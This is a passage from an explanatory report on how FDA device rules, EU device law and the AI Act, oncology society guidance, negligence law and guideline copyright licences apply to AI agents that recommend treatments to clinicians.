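FDA distinguishes between recommending a treatment and directing the clinician to give it. One of its examples of exempt software lists tests and treatments from clinical guidelines for adults with pneumonia symptoms. Software that outputs a single treatment does not meet the third condition for exemption, but FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One example is a program that suggests a specific antibiotic for the clinician to consider, based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. This program has weaker legal protection than exempt software because FDA can change its enforcement policy without a new law.

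This gives developers a legal reason to show every option the guideline allows. If an agent named only doxycycline for mild pneumonia in a patient with a penicillin allergy, it would be hard to argue that nothing else was appropriate, unless the hospital's protocol had ruled out NICE's other option, clarithromycin.

The exemption covers only software for health professionals. An agent that gives the same advice to patients or their families is a device.

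### Time-critical decisions

The FDA does not accept that a clinician can independently review advice meant for a critical, time-sensitive decision. It cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which increases when there is no time to consider anything else. Its examples of software that counts as a device include programs that raise an alarm for sepsis or recommend an antidote for digoxin poisoning.

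The agency moved most of this reasoning from the third condition to the fourth on January 6, 2026. National Law Review reported that one passage still placed it under the third and suggested this was an oversight. FDA removed the leftover references three weeks later, although several of its examples still cite both conditions.

A pneumonia agent that searches the record for signs of sepsis and alerts the doctor would therefore be a device. An agent that asks the doctor whether sepsis is suspected is less likely to be one, but its advice on treating the sepsis would again be time-critical. Under the emergency policy described earlier, an agent answers from memory when no specialist is available. This use would fall outside the exemption because it is urgent and the clinician would have no source to review.

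### Whether a quotation and a link would be enough

A quotation and a link would probably not satisfy FDA's recommendations, which cover the software and the patient as well as the source:

| What FDA recommends providing | Does a quotation with a link provide it? |
|---|---|
| The guideline, with its date or version | Yes, if the clinician can open that edition |
| The intended users and patients | No |
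| The patient data that the software needs | No |
| How the patient's data match the guideline's criteria | Partly, because it shows the criteria but not the match |
| Missing or unexpected data | No |
| How the developer built and tested the software | No |

A developer can put some of this in the product's labelling, but the details about the patient have to appear with the recommendation. For the patient with mild pneumonia, a fuller answer might look like this invented example:

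```
Matched:      adult; low severity (entered by doctor);
              penicillin allergy (hives after co-amoxiclav)
Not recorded: pregnancy, kidney function
Options:      doxycycline or clarithromycin, if not pregnant
Source:       NICE NG250, table row, page 19;
              notes, pages 20 and 24; date of edition
```

FDA describes a similar exempt program for kidney failure that lists treatment options from practice guidelines, explains how the patient meets the criteria for each, and reports missing data. By contrast, FDA considers a program that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies to be a device, because the program does not provide the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient.

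A developer could argue that the statute requires less. It requires only that the professional be able to review the basis, and FDA accepts other ways of achieving this. The argument is strongest for a simple tool that prints a complete recommendation with its exceptions. It is weaker for a language model that chooses among passages, because the link does not explain why the model chose that passage. If the model answered from memory and added the citation afterwards, the clinician would be reviewing text that the recommendation did not come from.

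FDA also warns against information overload and suggests putting the most important facts first. The health secretary can end the exemption for a particular software function by finding that its use is reasonably likely to have serious health consequences, then issuing an order after public comment.

### EU device law and the AI Act

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, covers software that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, such as treating individual patients. Such software is covered even if a doctor can check its sources. In a 2017 case under the earlier rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that a program that checks a patient's data for contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses is a medical device. Software that only searches a guideline library, without using patient data, is generally not considered a medical device.

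Software that informs treatment decisions is in risk class IIa or higher. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration or lead to surgery, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A cancer treatment agent could therefore be in class III. A notified body, which is an independent organisation that certifies devices, must assess products in all three classes. A hospital that builds an agent for its own use can avoid part of this process under certain conditions, for instance if no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs.

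The AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, a category that includes AI medical devices that need a notified body's assessment. Developers of these systems must manage risks, keep logs, help users interpret the output, and let a person override it. The EU postponed these duties in 2026. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval in June, and Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, gives the new dates:

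| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | Duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk rules for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as emergency patient triage |
| August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

Most treatment agents fall under the last date, but the device rules already apply to them. According to Wery (2026, *IA : que prévoit l'accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?*), the 2026 changes are also meant to remove double regulation. A developer should therefore check which duties now come from the AI Act and which from device law.

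### What ESMO asks of tools for clinicians

Professional bodies also set expectations. In 2025, the European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) published ELCAP, its guidance on language models. The society's president describes it in The ASCO Post's *ESMO Publishes Guidance on Large Language Model Use for Oncology Practice* as a framework that upholds clinical responsibility, transparency and data protection.

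ELCAP distinguishes between tools for patients, tools for clinicians and systems that run in the background of a hospital's records. For clinicians' tools, which include treatment agents, it calls for formal validation, openness about limitations and explicit human accountability for each decision. A citation helps a clinician check one answer, but it cannot replace a validation study or establish who is responsible. An ELCAP co-author argued for human oversight in The Cancer Letter's *ESMO publishes guidances on AI tools for clinicians, patients, and researchers*, warning that without it the tools "can go completely rogue and nobody notices".

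ELCAP covers assistive models that work under supervision, such as an agent that drafts a plan for a tumour board, but not an agent that orders drugs by itself. The guidance is not law, although a court could consider it when judging whether a hospital introduced such a tool responsibly.

### Guidelines in negligence cases

A patient who sues a clinician for negligence must show that the care fell below the legal standard and caused harm. Courts generally treat a guideline as evidence of that standard, not as the standard itself. Expert witnesses explain what the guideline recommends and whether it suited the patient. In England, a doctor has a defence if a responsible body of medical opinion supports the treatment and that opinion withstands logical analysis. A NICE guideline can be strong evidence on both points, but NICE tells clinicians that its guidelines do not override their responsibility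 to the individual patient.

In malpractice cases, US courts have traditionally relied heavily on what doctors customarily do. In 2024, the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, approved its first restatement of medical malpractice law. It defines reasonable care as the care, skill and knowledge that similar providers regard as competent in similar circumstances, and gives courts more room to find a common practice inadequate. This can make evidence-based guidelines more important to both sides, because a patient can cite one against an outdated practice and a doctor can cite one to defend departing from it. A restatement is influential but becomes law in a state only if that state's courts adopt it.

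Following a cited recommendation therefore helps a clinician only if the recommendation fits the patient. In the earlier example of doxycycline for a pregnant woman, the quoted row of NICE's table would be a poor defence because the patient's lawyer could point to the note that erythromycin is preferred. It would be especially poor if the doctor could have opened the page but did not.

Overriding a recommendation is not negligent in itself. The 87-year-old woman's prescribing cascade, for example, gave her doctor a patient-specific reason to depart from the guideline-directed plan. Clinicians should record such a reason at the time, because the agent's log may show that they saw the recommendation, and an unexplained departure is harder to defend.

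Courts have so far decided few cases about treatment advice from language models. However, the US exemption assumes that clinicians use their own judgement, and FDA does not review exempt software before hospitals use it, so a doctor would have difficulty arguing that they were entitled to trust the agent. Developers can also face claims. New EU rules explicitly make software makers liable for harm from defective products sold from December 9, 2026.

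### Copyright and licences

Copyright protects a guideline's wording and arrangement, not the medical facts in it. Anyone may write in their own words that doxycycline treats pneumonia. But storing a guideline makes a copy, and a close summary can count as an adaptation, which also needs permission. Short quotations often fall under exceptions such as fair use in the US or fair dealing in the UK. A website's terms can be stricter and may contractually bind a user who accepts them.

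The US National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN)'s *End User License Agreement* prohibits copying, processing or adapting NCCN guidelines, or using them as input to AI software, without a separate written agreement. Clinicians may read the guidelines to support their patients' care, but this permission does not cover pasting them into a chatbot. NCCN also forbids users to imply that modified content comes from its guidelines. A developer who condensed a guideline into a flowchart without permission would therefore break the terms by making the flowchart, and again by naming its source, which a grounded agent has to do.

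NICE lets people in the UK reuse much of its content free of charge under an open licence, but NICE excludes AI uses from that licence. Developers need written permission and a signed agreement, and NICE charges a fee for international use. The two publishers' standard terms affect each step of building an agent:

| Step | NCCN | NICE |
|---|---|---|
| Store the text and put it in a prompt | Needs a written agreement | Needs an AI licence |
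| Condense it into a flowchart or rules | Needs a written agreement | Needs an AI licence; the open licence also forbids changing recommendations or substantial algorithms |
| Quote a recommendation in the answer | Needs permission | Needs an AI licence; the open licence requires the published wording and an attribution |
| Link to the source | Free only for non-commercial links to the homepage | Open licence asks for a link where possible |

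NCCN's permissions page says that an agent needs NCCN's written permission to link directly to a guideline passage. This conflicts with what FDA wants, which is for clinicians to have the basis for a recommendation. A link to the NCCN homepage leaves the doctor to find the right guideline, version and page.

NICE's rule against changing recommendations also applies to distillation. The pneumonia flowchart shown earlier turned NICE's note on pregnancy into a yes-or-no question, a change the open licence would not allow even if no AI were involved. A developer should therefore ask for an AI licence that includes the right to condense NICE's text.

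A NICE licence does not cover all the material a developer may need. NICE's pneumonia guideline relies on the British National Formulary for some prescribing checks, but NICE's *Is there any content I cannot reuse?* lists the formulary as third-party material, so the developer needs a separate agreement to use it.

Large companies, at least, can license guideline text. The ASCO Post's *NCCN Guidelines to Be Integrated Into OpenEvidence's Medical AI Platform* describes an agreement that lets OpenEvidence include NCCN's guidelines in its AI service, with links to the source documents. A hospital can use its own protocols more freely, but passages it copied from another publisher keep their original copyright. Guidelines that US federal employees write as part of their work generally have no copyright in the US.

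If NCCN refuses permission, the agent can still tell the doctor that NCCN has a guideline on the patient's cancer and that the doctor can read it on NCCN's website.
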